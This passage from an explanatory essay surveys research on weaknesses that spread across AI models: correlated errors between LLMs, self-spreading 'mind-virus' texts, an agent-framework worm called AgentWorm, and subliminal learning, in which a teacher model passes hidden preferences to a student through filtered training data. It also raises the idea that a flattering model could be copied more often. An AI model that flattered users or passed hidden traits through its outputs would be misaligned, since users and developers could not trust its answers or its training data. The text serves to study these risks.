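Similar themes in different users' personas are not good evidence of selection either. Papadopoulos and colleagues checked whether breeding had produced the related themes they noticed in their texts. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 99 per cent of the successful texts, but also in 96 per cent of texts that a language model wrote from the same prompt without selection. Models apparently tend to write this way when asked for an idea that spreads. Seeds use other people's resources and can pass on their differences, but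 nobody has shown that seeds that spread better displaced the rest.

### Errors that different models share

A parasite that infects one model can spread further if other models have the same weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models picking wrong answers at random would agree on a third of the questions that both got wrong, but on average pairs agreed on 60 per cent. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

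Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be misleading, because if an answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both choose the correct answer and both be marked wrong.

Even a modest overlap in flaws can remove most of the protection that diversity offers against losing every agent at once. In the earlier example, each of ten designs had a 10 per cent chance of being vulnerable. If half of that chance comes from a flaw that all ten share, the chance of losing every agent is about 5 per cent instead of one in ten billion.

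Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 companies each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. In the simulation, about 20 per cent received none. Many may have been poor matches for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

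Wrong answers in a test are also an indirect measure of weakness to parasites. In the mind-virus experiments, models ranged from completely immune to highly susceptible, and texts that worked on one model often failed on others. Those differences give a mixed population some protection. But agents on different models may still share software and default settings, so a company could switch models and keep the same weakness. AgentWorm attacked an agent framework that can run several models, and none of the public configurations its researchers examined had the critical defences switched on.

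### Traits that pass through training data

Some traits pass more easily between models that share an origin. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a "student" model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer owls too, although its training data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues held that the effect works through numbers only if teacher and student start from the same base model.

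Later experiments weakened that rule but did not overturn it. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer of preferences for trees and colours between small models with different architectures, though not for every tree and colour in every comparison. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for why transfer is weaker between different models. A trait corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Part of that direction is specific to the model, so the resulting patterns in the data have less effect on a different model.

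Subliminal traits therefore resemble the specialist parasite in the RNA droplets, which only host 2's enzyme could copy. Other traits are more like the generalist parasite. In a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary questions, and researchers remove every answer that mentions the preference. The trait can still pass between different models. Feng and colleagues note that subtle traces of the preference remain in the text, and that people and models can often find them. Any model that understands the text could pick up these traces.

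Subliminal transfer also occurs only under narrow conditions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50 per cent of answers when given the same standing instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was about 13 per cent, close to the 9 per cent before training. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, a low-compute training method that makes only restricted changes to a model's weights.

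Feng and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They trained a student model on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time when changes to its weights were most tightly restricted, and 3 per cent of the time when training could change all the weights. Unrestricted training also transferred the preference, but needed far more data. A developer therefore cannot assume that keeping changes to a model small will keep hidden traits out.

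A subliminal trait gets into a new model through training on a developer's computers, and the new model could then pass it on. But the trait is a replicator only if it affects how often it gets copied. A love of owls gives nobody a reason to train on a model's output, whereas a tendency to flatter might be copied more often if users' approval led developers to collect more of that model's answers as training data. Researchers chose both the trait and the teacher in the experiments, so the results show that a trait can be inherited this way but not that any trait has become more common as a result.
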